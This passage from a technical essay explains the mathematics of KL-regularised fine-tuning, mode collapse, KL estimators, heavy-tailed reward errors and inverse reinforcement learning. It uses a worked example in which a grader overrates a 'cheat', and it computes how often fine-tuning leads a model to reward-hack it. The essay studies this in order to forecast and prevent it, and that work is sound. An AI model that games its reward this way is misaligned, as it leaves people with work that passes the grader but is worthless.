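The cheat has the higher reward in every row, but whether it becomes common depends as much on the reference model as on $\beta$. If that model cheats once in a million answers instead of once in a thousand, there are only 0.11 cheats per honest answer at a $\beta$ of 0.1, and the two become equally common only when $\beta$ falls to 0.082. A response that is ten times rarer in the reference model needs an extra $2.3\beta$ of reward to end up just as common after fine-tuning. A reward that was safe for one model may therefore lead to frequent cheating in another that starts out cheating more often.

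A developer can make the forecast without training anything:

1. Sample many responses from the reference model.
2. Score each one with the reward function.
3. Give each response a weight of $\exp(r/\beta)$.
4. Add up the weights for each kind of behaviour and divide by the total.

Averaging the rewards within each kind of behaviour before calculating its weight gives the wrong answer. If half the honest solutions had a reward of 0.5 and half had 1.5, their average reward would be 1. But at a $\beta$ of 0.1, their combined weight would be 74 times as large as if they all had a reward of 1, and honest solutions would make up 40% of the total instead of 0.9%.

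The method also can't forecast a behaviour that doesn't appear in the sample. If the reference model produces a cheat with probability 0.001, there is a 61% chance that a sample of 500 responses contains no example of it. The method would then forecast 0% cheating, when the correct figure at a $\beta$ of 0.1 is 99%. If developers suspect a particular cheat, they can write it out and compute its probability under the reference model.

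### Why the optimum often has little variety

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested the formula in a simulation with two groups of good responses. The first had a reward of 0.75 and a log probability of about −4.05 under the reference policy, and the second had a reward of 1 and a log probability of about −5.95. The formula predicts that the two groups will be equally likely after training when $\beta$ is $0.25/1.90$, or about 0.132. As predicted, the trained policy made the first group more likely at a $\beta$ of 0.15 and the second more likely at 0.10.

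Fine-tuned models often give nearly the same answer every time, which researchers call mode collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this is often the correct solution to the problem developers set. They describe a $\beta$ of 0.001 as common. At that setting, if two responses are equally likely under the reference model and one has a reward 0.1 higher, the optimal model is more than $10^{43}$ times as likely to give the higher-reward response. Reward models seldom give two responses exactly the same score, so almost all the probability goes to the few highest-scoring responses.

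Giving every correct answer the same reward doesn't restore variety either. The exponential factor is then the same for all of them, so they keep their relative probabilities from the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. If one correct proof is a thousand times as likely as another under the reference model, it is also a thousand times as likely under the optimal policy.

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number. They tried several values of $\beta$, and all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model already gave more often. Because both answers earned the same reward, the optimum would have kept the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so some of the collapse must have come from the training process. The formula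 certainly can't explain a run that settled on 2, the less likely answer.

Their remedy adjusts the reward of every response that scores above a chosen threshold to compensate exactly for its rarity in the reference model, so the optimum makes all these responses equally likely. With this change, many runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often. The remedy would also make a rare cheat as likely as the other responses if it scored above the threshold, so it is safe only with a grader that catches cheats.

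In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) instead attribute the collapse to the direction of the KL divergence that training minimises between the policy and its target. They studied GRPO, a widely used fine-tuning algorithm. The usual direction, reverse KL, puts the policy first, as in $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. It penalises a policy heavily for giving responses that the target makes very unlikely, but only mildly for leaving out some that the target includes. Forward KL swaps the two distributions and penalises omissions heavily.

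GX-Chen and colleagues had already argued that this difference matters mainly for policies too simple to match the target, since a flexible policy can match it in either direction. Li and colleagues' method raised average solution quality on a set of text-based optimisation puzzles from 40.1% to 43.9%, but this doesn't settle the question because the method changed the target as well as the measure of distance. They describe standard GRPO as targeting the single response with the highest reward, and their added term as targeting a spread of responses weighted by exponentiated reward.

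### When the model can't represent the target

Dymetman studies binary rewards, which are 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one. If the reference model gives valid answers a share $A$ of the time, the optimum does so with probability

$$\mu = \frac{A\,e^{1/\beta}}{1 - A + A\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

To reach 90% valid answers, developers need a $\beta$ of 0.23 if 10% of the reference model's answers are valid, and 0.45 if 50% are. Dymetman suggests choosing the target share first and calculating $\beta$ from it, because the same $\beta$ produces different shares of valid answers with different reference models.

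As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with every invalid answer removed and the relative probabilities of the valid ones unchanged. Fine-tuned models often lose more variety than the filtered model does, and Dymetman's explanation is that a real network may be unable to represent it.

He illustrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, so 9 of the 27 are valid. The policy's choice of last token depends only on the middle one, so it can't reproduce the filtered model, but it can still produce valid sequences by repeating one token. At a $\beta$ of 0.2, gradient ascent put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222. At 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model gives about 49% of its probability to the six valid sequences that don't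 repeat a single token, which the policy had almost stopped producing.

The policy's limits don't explain the final step, from three sequences to one. A policy that picks any first token and then copies it twice is always valid, and it can stay closer to the reference model than one that always outputs 000. It therefore scores higher on the objective, but gradient ascent failed to find it. Dymetman also reports that, when $\beta$ is small, collapse occurs even in a policy that can represent the filtered model.

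For binary rewards, the formula is better at predicting how many answers will be valid than which valid answers the model will give.

### What the code actually penalises

Nobody can compute the KL divergence over all possible responses, so training software estimates it from samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared two common estimates, which they compute for each token from the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give it:

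$$\text{K1} = \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} \qquad \text{K3} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - 1 + \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

Both estimates have the right average. But training follows the gradient of the penalty, which depends on where the programmer puts the estimate. The algorithm treats an estimate in the reward as a fixed score, but differentiates an estimate in the loss. The table shows what happens when the model trains on responses it has just generated.

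| Estimate | Where it goes | What training penalises, on average | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K1 | Reward | The stated KL divergence | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Nothing; it only adds noise | Often unstable |
| K3 | Reward | The stated divergence plus an error | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | Loss | Forward KL at each token | Stable |

GRPO uses the version in the last row. When Shah and colleagues fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on maths problems, putting K1 in the reward gave better results than putting K3 in the loss, both on maths and on college science questions.

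The choice can change the forecast completely. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for a forward KL penalty:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is the number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose each answer in the programming example were a single token, so that a penalty on each token is the same as a penalty on the whole response. At a $\beta$ of 0.5, the model would then cheat 70% of the time instead of 2%. Forward KL penalises the policy for abandoning the reference model's common answers, but hardly at all for making a rare answer common. With longer responses, the sum is harder, but there is no reason to expect the original formula to hold.

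GRPO also divides the rewards by their standard deviation within each group of sampled responses, as Li and colleagues describe. If 10% of the responses in a group have a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, the standard deviation is 0.3, so a difference of 1 becomes about 3.3. If 50% have a reward of 1, the difference becomes 2. The effective strength of the penalty therefore varies between prompts and during training, even if $\beta$ is fixed.

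### Training without a KL penalty

Many developers now set $\beta$ to zero for tasks with checkable answers. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) shows that the optimal policy then always chooses a response with the highest reward. In the programming example, this policy always cheats, however rarely the reference model did. If several responses tie for the highest reward, any mixture of them is optimal, so the objective doesn't determine which ones the model will give.

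Weak penalties work well on maths. Mittal and colleagues found that lowering $\beta$ raised accuracy on a standard set of problems and made it more stable. Shah and colleagues also got better results with a lower $\beta$ when they trained on responses from the current model. But large-scale runs often save time by training on responses from older versions of the model. With those responses, training became unstable without a penalty, and either of the two stable versions of the penalty in the table prevented this.

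Korbak and colleagues argued that training on reward alone unavoidably leads to a degenerate model, even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. Accuracy on maths problems can't disprove this, because a model that gives the same correct solution every time still gets full marks. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure towards collapse to the goal of maximising expected reward. A KL penalty only counteracts that pressure and doesn't remove its source.

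### When errors in the reward have heavy tails

The formula requires $Z$ to be finite. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examine what can happen when it isn't. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of a response and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential:

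$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad\text{for all } t > 0$$

If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, $Z$ is infinite at every $\beta$ and there is no optimum. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can then have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the reference model is arbitrarily close to zero.

We can build such a policy by picking a very high reward $x$ and raising the probability of exceeding it to $10/x$. The table shows the KL divergence when the original probability was $1/x^2$ (a heavy tail) and when it was $e^{-x}$ (a light tail). The average reward rises by about 20 with the heavy tail and about 10 with the light one.

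| Reward level $x$ | New probability of exceeding it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the policy can get the larger gain for almost no penalty by very rarely giving a vastly overrated response and otherwise responding as before. If the true value is light-tailed, its average therefore stays close to the reference model's, however high the proxy reward goes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

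They also prove that if $V$ and $X$ are independent and both light-tailed, $V$ has no upper limit, and $U$ has a continuous distribution, then the true value at the optimum grows without limit as $\beta$ falls to zero. They acknowledge that the independence condition is doubtful. The cheat in the programming example violates it, because the grader's largest error falls on a worthless answer. The rewards in that example never exceed 2, so they have no tail, but the optimum at a $\beta$ of 0.1 still cheats almost all the time.

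Kwa and colleagues checked which case applies in practice for two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. The Pythia model's scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model did too, but its scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

Sampling rarely produces extreme rewards, so they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would overrate. Using the best one they found 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, but would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 because the sequence is so improbable. These tests measure the reward rather than its error, but a light-tailed reward makes a heavy-tailed error unlikely.

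*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also describes common open-source reward models as often roughly light-tailed on prompts like those they were trained on, so its experiments had to use artificial heavy tails. There is little evidence so far that catastrophic Goodhart affects existing reward models, but it is a reason to measure the tails of a new reward model's scores or to cap those scores.

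Even with a heavy-tailed error, training might not find the catastrophic policies. Kwa and colleagues think that, with a fixed $\beta$, training would more likely keep increasing both the reward and the KL divergence, and might increase the true value too. They consider catastrophe more likely when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target.

### Forecasts for unfinished training

Training usually stops before it reaches the optimum, but the formula can still be informative. Under idealised learning, according to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, the logarithm of the ratio between two responses' probabilities changes linearly. In the simplest case, without a KL penalty, each response's log probability rises at a rate equal to its reward minus the current average. After training for a time $t$,

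$$\log\frac{\pi_t(y_1)}{\pi_t(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + t\,\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big)$$

This is the formula for the KL-regularised optimum with $t$ in place of $1/\beta$, so stopping early has the same effect as a penalty. As training continues, the model's cheating rate follows the rows of the cheating table from top to bottom. The rate rises from 2% at $t = 2$ to 99% at $t = 10$, so a low rate early in training is weak evidence about the rate later.

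The forecast is most reliable when the response with the higher reward is also more likely at the start. It then remains more likely at every $\beta$ and throughout training. If the rarer response has the higher reward, the formula still predicts that its probability will rise relative to the other's, but predicting when it will become the more likely one requires $\beta$ or $t$. For responses with equal rewards, the predicted ratio is unreliable, as the runs that collapsed onto one number showed.

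Korbak and colleagues cite a finding by Bai and others that average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout training, and say that the Bayesian view has yet to explain it. The formula gives this relation if rewards under the reference model are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The optimum for each $\beta$ then has an average reward $\sigma^2/\beta$ higher than the reference model's and a KL divergence of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, so the gain is $\sigma\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. A model that passes through these optima in turn would follow the observed curve, although other paths might produce it too.

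The optimum can also perform much worse than a checkpoint from earlier in training. Mittal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with the starting model's own log probability as the reward. Its accuracy on the maths problems was 63.5% at the best checkpoint and 19.6% at the end. Accuracy fell because every extra token lowers a response's probability, so very short answers get the highest reward. When they fixed the response length, accuracy fell only from 63.1% to 60.0%.

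Training can reinforce only the responses it samples. Take the cheat with a starting probability of one in a million, and suppose a run samples 1,000 responses to that prompt at each of 500 steps. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, the optimal model would cheat about 10% of the time. But if nothing else in training makes the cheat more likely, there is a 61% chance that the run never samples it, in which case the model won't learn it.

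## What demonstrations and comparisons can settle about a reward

In inverse reinforcement learning, a researcher watches an agent, usually a person, and looks for a reward function that would explain its behaviour. If the only aim is to reproduce that behaviour in the same environment, copying the agent's actions is enough. A reward is useful when the environment will change, for example when people demonstrate driving on a test track and a car must then drive through a city.

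Watching an expert who always acts optimally reveals very little about the reward. A reward that is the same everywhere makes every action optimal, so it fits any behaviour. An expert who always turns left shows that left is at least as good as right, but not by how much. Researchers therefore often assume a soft-optimal expert, who sometimes picks worse options, but less often the worse they are. How often the expert picks each option then shows how much better one is than another. At a temperature of 1, if the expert picks one option 73% of the time and the other 27%, the first option's value is about 1 higher.

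### From choices back to rewards

Suppose the researcher knows the temperature $\alpha$, the discount factor $\gamma$ and the environment's transition probabilities, and has watched the agent long enough to know its policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ exactly. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) works out which rewards are consistent with that policy. The argument has four steps.

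1. A soft-optimal expert satisfies $\alpha\log\pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Choices in a state therefore reveal how much better one action is than another, counting everything that follows.
2. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of where it leads. Substituting this and rearranging gives

$$r(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right]$$

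3. Behaviour determines the first term but not $V$. Pick any number for each state, call these numbers $V$, and compute $r$ from the formula.
4. Under this reward, the chosen numbers solve the soft Bellman equations, because the expert's probabilities in each state add up to 1. Those equations have only one solution when $\gamma$ is below 1, so the numbers really are the soft values and the expert's policy really is soft-optimal.

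Every choice of $V$ thus gives a reward function that explains the behaviour perfectly. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function has 40 unknown values. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the behaviour gives only 30 independent numbers, which leaves 10 degrees of freedom, one per state.

Any two of these rewards differ by potential shaping, averaged over the next state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) traces this result to a 2002 proof by economists for models of people with private shocks. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues show that if the reward may also depend on the state that results from an action, demonstrations can't reveal S'-redistribution either.

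They also show that behaviour doesn't constrain the reward at all in situations the expert can't reach. A soft-optimal expert eventually tries every action, so unlimited data covers every situation it can reach. An optimal expert's behaviour constrains the reward less. For example, a driver who never leaves the road shows that leaving it isn't better than staying on, but a penalty of 1 and a penalty of 1,000 could explain this equally well.

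### Two explanations of a walk home

Suppose a woman walks home from work by a main road or by a lake path. The lake path passes a bandstand, where a band plays every evening. There is no discounting, the temperature is 1, and she takes the lake path 73% of the time. Two rewards explain this:

| Explanation | Road | Lake path | Band | Takes lake path now | Takes lake path if the band leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
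| She likes the music | 1 | 0 | 2 | 73% | 27% |
| She likes the lake | 1 | 2 | 0 | 73% | 73% |

Both explanations give the walk by the lake a total of 2 and the road a total of 1, so watching her for a thousand more evenings won't help us choose between them. But if the band leaves and a robot has to choose the better route for her, it will choose the road under the first reward and the lake under the second.

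A learning algorithm has to output a particular reward, so its design determines which one. One option is to set $V$ to zero everywhere, which makes the reward equal to $\alpha\log\pi(a \mid s)$. In this example, that gives −0.31 for the lake path, −1.31 for the road and 0 for the band, which suggests that she likes the lake. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods implicitly make this choice, which amounts to assuming a myopic expert, who cares only about the immediate reward.

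### What a second environment adds

The obvious remedy is to watch her on evenings when the band is away. If she then takes the lake path 27% of the time, the path alone is worth 1 less than the road. Since the path and the band together are worth 1 more than the road, the band is worth 2.

Watching someone with the same tastes but a different discount factor can also help. Suppose a less patient walker discounts by 0.5 per step and the band comes one step after the path. If both walkers like the music, the band is worth 1 to the impatient walker at the moment of choosing, so they pick each route half the time. If both like the lake, the impatient walker still takes the lake path 73% of the time.

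Cao and colleagues prove the general version. If two soft-optimal experts share a reward but differ in discount factor or environment, their behaviour determines that reward up to an added constant, provided that no shaping other than adding a constant leaves both experts' behaviour unchanged. This condition usually holds if actions have sufficiently varied effects. In a task that never ends, the added constant doesn't affect behaviour.

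The two environments also need to differ enough for a precise estimate. Suppose the band misses one evening in ten in the second environment, and the walker chooses her route before finding out whether it is playing. The lead of the lake path then falls only from 1 to 0.8, and the researcher must multiply that difference by ten to get the band's worth. After about 2,000 evenings in each environment, the standard error is about 0.05 for each estimated lead and about 0.7 for the band's worth. If the band were away every evening in the second environment, the standard error of its worth would be about 0.07 after the same number of evenings.

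Observing an expert who faces a deadline can replace observing them in a second environment. The expert's choices on the last step depend only on immediate reward, so they reveal differences in it, and earlier choices then reveal the value of future rewards. Cao and colleagues show that observing choices with a deadline identifies the reward up to a constant if the reward doesn't change over time, the researcher knows any final payoff, and the expert's possible paths are varied enough. In a deterministic environment where the expert can wait at the start and reach every state within $d$ moves, a horizon of $d+1$ steps is enough.

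### What a normalisation adds

Economists usually have data from only one environment, so they fill in the missing numbers by assumption. They choose one action in each state, called the anchor, and set its reward in advance. In a well-known model of when a bus company replaces its engines, the anchor is replacement, and the researcher specifies the replacement cost.

Kang gives the proof that this identifies everything else. Set the anchor's reward to 0 and the temperature to 1. The formula for the reward then becomes an equation in $V$ alone:

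$$V(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s') \mid s, a_{\text{anchor}}\right] - \log\pi(a_{\text{anchor}} \mid s)$$

This has one solution, and substituting it back into the formula gives the reward of every other action.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because a reward of this form can represent any behaviour. That is true in the environment the data came from, but in a new environment the anchor is a factual claim. The walker has only one thing to do at the bandstand, so hearing the band is the anchor there. Setting its reward to 0 assumes that she doesn't care about music. If she does love music, the resulting reward wrongly predicts that she will keep to the lake path after the band leaves. The bus company's anchor is safer because somebody can look up the price of an engine.

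Another option is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method from 2017, trains a classifier to tell the expert's steps from an imitator's and splits the classifier's score into a reward and a potential. Kang shows that, at the method's ideal solution, the score equals the logarithm of the expert's choice probabilities, which one could estimate by counting the expert's choices. Recovering a reward from that score requires a state-only reward, deterministic transitions, a sufficiently connected environment and training that reaches the exact solution. If any of these conditions fails, the shaping ambiguity returns.

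Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume the normalisation is correct and study how estimation errors carry over to the new environment. The simple procedure estimates the reward from the expert's behaviour and then plans as if that estimate were exact, so small errors in it pass straight into the plan. Their alternative solves both problems together, which cancels the leading effect of one source of error, namely that the estimated values don't exactly satisfy the old environment's equations. Tests of both procedures in a simulator of sepsis treatment supported the theory. With unlimited data the two procedures give the same answer, which will be wrong if the normalisation is false.

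### What comparisons settle

A judge who compares clips of behaviour can be shown a choice the walker never faces, such as the lake path without the band against the main road. A judge who shares the walker's taste for music picks the road 73% of the time, while one who shares her love of the lake picks the lake path 73% of the time.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that how much comparisons determine about a reward depends on the clips being compared and on the judge's mistakes. Their theorems assume unlimited data, and the table leaves out steps that are impossible or unreachable.

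| Data | What remains undetermined |
| --- | --- |
| Choices of a soft-optimal expert | Shaping and S'-redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length, from any starting point | Nothing |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states |
| Preferences between gambles over whole episodes | The same shaping, and the scale of the rewards |

"Noisy" means that judges follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with each clip's total reward as its strength. The noise helps because the frequency of mistakes shows how much the clips differ in reward. A judge who never errs reveals only the order of the clips, which isn't enough for an agent that has to weigh risks.

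The second row depends on some odd comparisons, such as a single step against an empty clip, but judges usually see clips of equal length. Adding a constant to the reward of every step then changes both totals equally, so we can't infer the constant from the data. As the earlier loop example showed, that constant can determine whether an agent ever finishes its task.

In a fixed environment, much of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, all the rewards that fit a soft-optimal expert have the same optimal policies there. Combining two sources reduces ambiguity only if each determines something the other doesn't, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues observe that most sources leave similar ambiguities within a single environment.

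### Preferences or mistakes

So far we have assumed that the learner knows exactly how the expert's behaviour follows from the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that anyone will ever have an exact model of this relationship for people, because a complete one would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science. Standard models assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and are neutral about risk, but many experiments contradict these assumptions.

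It would be convenient to learn the model of the person from the same behaviour as the reward. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue that this can't work. They treat behaviour as the output of a planner, which is a rule that turns a reward into a policy. A woman who always takes the lake path might have any of these combinations:

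- a perfectly rational planner and a reward of 1 for whatever she actually does
- a planner that always makes the worst choice, and a reward of −1 for whatever she does
- a planner that ignores rewards and outputs her habits, with a reward of zero everywhere

All three predict the same action in every situation, so even complete knowledge of her policy can't separate them.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help identify the true one. An explanation is simpler if a shorter computer program can express it. Any planner and reward that reproduce her behaviour together form a program for that behaviour, so they can't be much shorter than the shortest such program. Each combination in the list only adds a short instruction to that program, such as "reward whatever this program does", so all three are close to the simplest possible explanation. The true explanation is probably longer,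 because it also has to specify which parts of her behaviour come from her tastes and which from her biases.

But a learner doesn't have to start from behaviour alone. If we know that a chess player wants to win, we can treat the loss of a queen as a blunder rather than as evidence that the player prefers to lose queens. A learner can study the player's mistakes in games where the aim is known, then use the resulting planner to infer the aim where it isn't. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but argue that the knowledge that the player wants to win has to come from outside the data.

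Such assumptions don't make the problem easy. Skalse and Abate describe a 2019 experiment in which Shah and others learned the planner and the reward in separate steps and met significant practical difficulties. The method also assumes that people make the same kinds of mistake in both settings, but someone who plays chess carefully may be careless about a pension.

### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

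In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that a nearly correct model of the person guarantees a nearly correct reward when the error is in one parameter, but not when it is in others. They measure errors in the reward with a STARC distance, which is 0 when two rewards rank policies identically and 1 when they rank them in reverse.

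A wrong temperature only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

However small the error in the discount factor, there are rewards for which the distance is about 0.5 or more. Suppose the walker discounts by 0.89 per step and the learner assumes 0.9. The learner can infer that the lake path plus 0.9 times the band must exceed the road by some amount, but it can split that total between path and band in any way. When the learned reward is applied with the true discount, it undervalues the lake route by 0.01 times the inferred worth of the band. If that worth is 2, the error is a negligible 0.02. If the learner has given the band 1,000 and the path about −900, the error is 10, which is enough to reverse the recommendation.

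The same theorem holds when the learner has the wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate use a grid whose edges wrap round and whose floor is slippery, so that an agent trying to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. Suppose the true reward is −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal to the right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Trying to go right then earns 1 on average, so the expert mostly goes right. A learner who believes the floor is dry concludes that moving right is good, but on a dry floor the agent would earn −1 for going right and 1 for going left.

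Small errors in estimating the expert's choices can also lead to large errors in the inferred reward. An expert who gains 0.01 from going left goes left 50.25% of the time, and one who loses 0.01 does so 49.75% of the time. Their rewards are exact opposites, but it takes about 40,000 observed choices to reduce the standard error to 0.25 percentage points. Excluding small rewards doesn't solve this, because a reward can contain large terms that no choice affects.

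These are worst-case results, so a single awkward pair of rewards is enough to prove them. The discount example depends on a large bonus that almost cancels a large penalty, and the last example involves very little reward in absolute terms. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of possible rewards might avoid some of the problems, if the true reward stays in the set. The experimental evidence is also milder. Their longer treatment cites a 2021 study by Chan and others, in which wrong models of the person caused large errors in the inferred reward but better models reduced them. Given these theorems, I would repeat the inference with several plausible discount factors and models of the person, and distrust any conclusion that changes.

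### Judges who score decisions instead of totals

Learning a reward from comparisons also requires a model of the judge. The usual model assumes that judges compare the total reward in each clip. Suppose the only reward is for reaching a goal. One clip shows an agent heading towards the goal and another shows an agent heading away, but neither agent reaches it. Both totals are 0, so the model predicts an even split, but most people would choose the agent heading towards the goal.

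In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose a model in which judges instead compare regret, meaning how far the decisions in each clip fall short of the best ones available. They found that this model predicts real people's choices better, and proved that unlimited comparisons of this kind identify a reward equivalent to the true one.

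If a learner assumes that judges compare behaviour by total reward when they actually compare it by regret, it learns the wrong quantity. Knox and colleagues explain in a 2023 follow-up paper that it learns roughly the optimal advantage, which is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for the others. In a deterministic environment, the optimal advantage equals the true reward plus potential shaping, with each state's optimal value as the potential. It therefore ranks policies in the same order as the true reward, as long as the environment doesn't change.

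This can go wrong in two ways, one of which is a change of environment. For the walker who likes music, the advantage is 0 for the lake path, −1 for the road and 0 for hearing the band. If those numbers are used as rewards for each choice of route, the lake path still has a higher reward than the road after the band has gone.

Comparing clips of equal length also leaves a constant undetermined. Suppose each step on the way to a goal has a true reward of −1. Stepping away from the goal has an advantage of −2 and stepping back towards it has an advantage of 0, so a two-step loop should total −2. If the learned numbers are all 1.5 too high, the loop appears to total 1, and an agent that doesn't discount can collect more by repeating the loop than by reaching the goal.

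### Inferring the reward behind a language model

A reward is in some ways easier to infer from a fine-tuned language model than from a person, because the model's developers know what objective they gave it and anyone with the weights can compute the probability of any response. If training maximised reward minus a KL penalty and reached the optimum, the formula from the previous section gives each response's reward as $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after fine-tuning to its probability before, plus one unknown constant per prompt. These constants are the only unknowns because a response doesn't affect the next prompt, so there are no future values to confuse with the reward.

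In the earlier programming example with a $\beta$ of 0.2, fine-tuning raised the share of honest solutions from 20% to 57% and the share of cheats from 0.1% to 42%. The natural logarithms of the ratios 57/20 and 42/0.1 are 1.05 and 6.04. Multiplying their difference by 0.2 gives 1.0, which is how much more reward the grader gave a cheat than an honest solution.

The calculation always returns a reward for which the finished model would be optimal, even if training never reached the optimum of the reward the developers used. In some of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs, the model collapsed onto the number 1, although 1 and 2 had earned the same reward. For one of those runs, the calculation would give 1 a much higher reward than 2. The recovered reward may describe the model well, but it can mislead an auditor who wants to know what the developers rewarded.

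In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz and colleagues tried to recover such rewards by applying inverse reinforcement learning to language models fine-tuned to be less toxic. The best recovered reward agreed with human preference labels about 80% of the time. This is good evidence that the method detected the aim of the training, which the researchers already knew. It is much weaker evidence that they found the original reward, because many different functions could score toxic text below harmless text. The researchers discuss this non-identifiability in the paper.

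### Low error and high regret

With limited data, a learned reward also contains statistical error. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that, for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, so four times as many demonstrations halve the error. The guarantee doesn't require the expert to visit every state.

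But the error measure counts a change in the weights only as much as that change affects the expert's behaviour. Raising the weight on the lake and lowering the weight on the band by the same amount doesn't change how the walker behaves, so it adds nothing to the measured error. The error can therefore shrink to zero while the learner remains entirely wrong about which of the two she likes.

Developers usually check a reward model by its average error on data like the training data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Fluri and colleagues show that a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret after optimisation if the data gives some probability to everything the agent could do. But they also show that, for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model achieves that error and still leads to a policy with high regret.

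A single choice between responses shows how low "sufficiently low" must be. If an optimiser prefers a response that is worse than the best one by $L$, the reward model's errors on those two responses must add up to at least $L$. If every response also has a probability of at least $p$ in the data, the average error is at least $pL$. An average error below $pL$ therefore rules out a regret of $L$ or more. With $p = 1/10{,}000$ and $L = 0.5$, the average error has to be below 0.00005. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, so no achievable error satisfies the condition for language models.

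Suppose that 9,999 responses in 10,000 are worth 1 and the reward model scores them perfectly. The remaining response is worthless, but the model gives it 2, so an optimiser with no penalty produces it every time. The average error is 0.0002, and a test set of 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of not containing the bad one.

Fluri and colleagues show that similar failures still occur when a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model. If the reference model produces responses in the same proportions as the data, the optimal policy gives the worthless response 1.5% of the time when the penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.2. When $\beta$ is 0.1, this rises to 69%, and the average true reward falls from almost 1 to 0.31. The reward model and its test error are the same in both cases.

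## Inspecting a learned reward model

A low test error doesn't show which responses a reward model overrates, so researchers also examine the model itself. Their methods depend on their access. Anyone who can get scores can rank responses or see how a score changes after an edit. Someone with the model's weights can also study its internal calculations, and a developer who hasn't trained the reward model yet can choose a form that people can read.

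### Scoring every one-token reply

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tried every possible one-token reply to a question about values:

1. Choose a question that one word can answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"
2. Submit each token in the vocabulary as the reply. Models built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000 tokens, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000.
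3. Sort the tokens by score.

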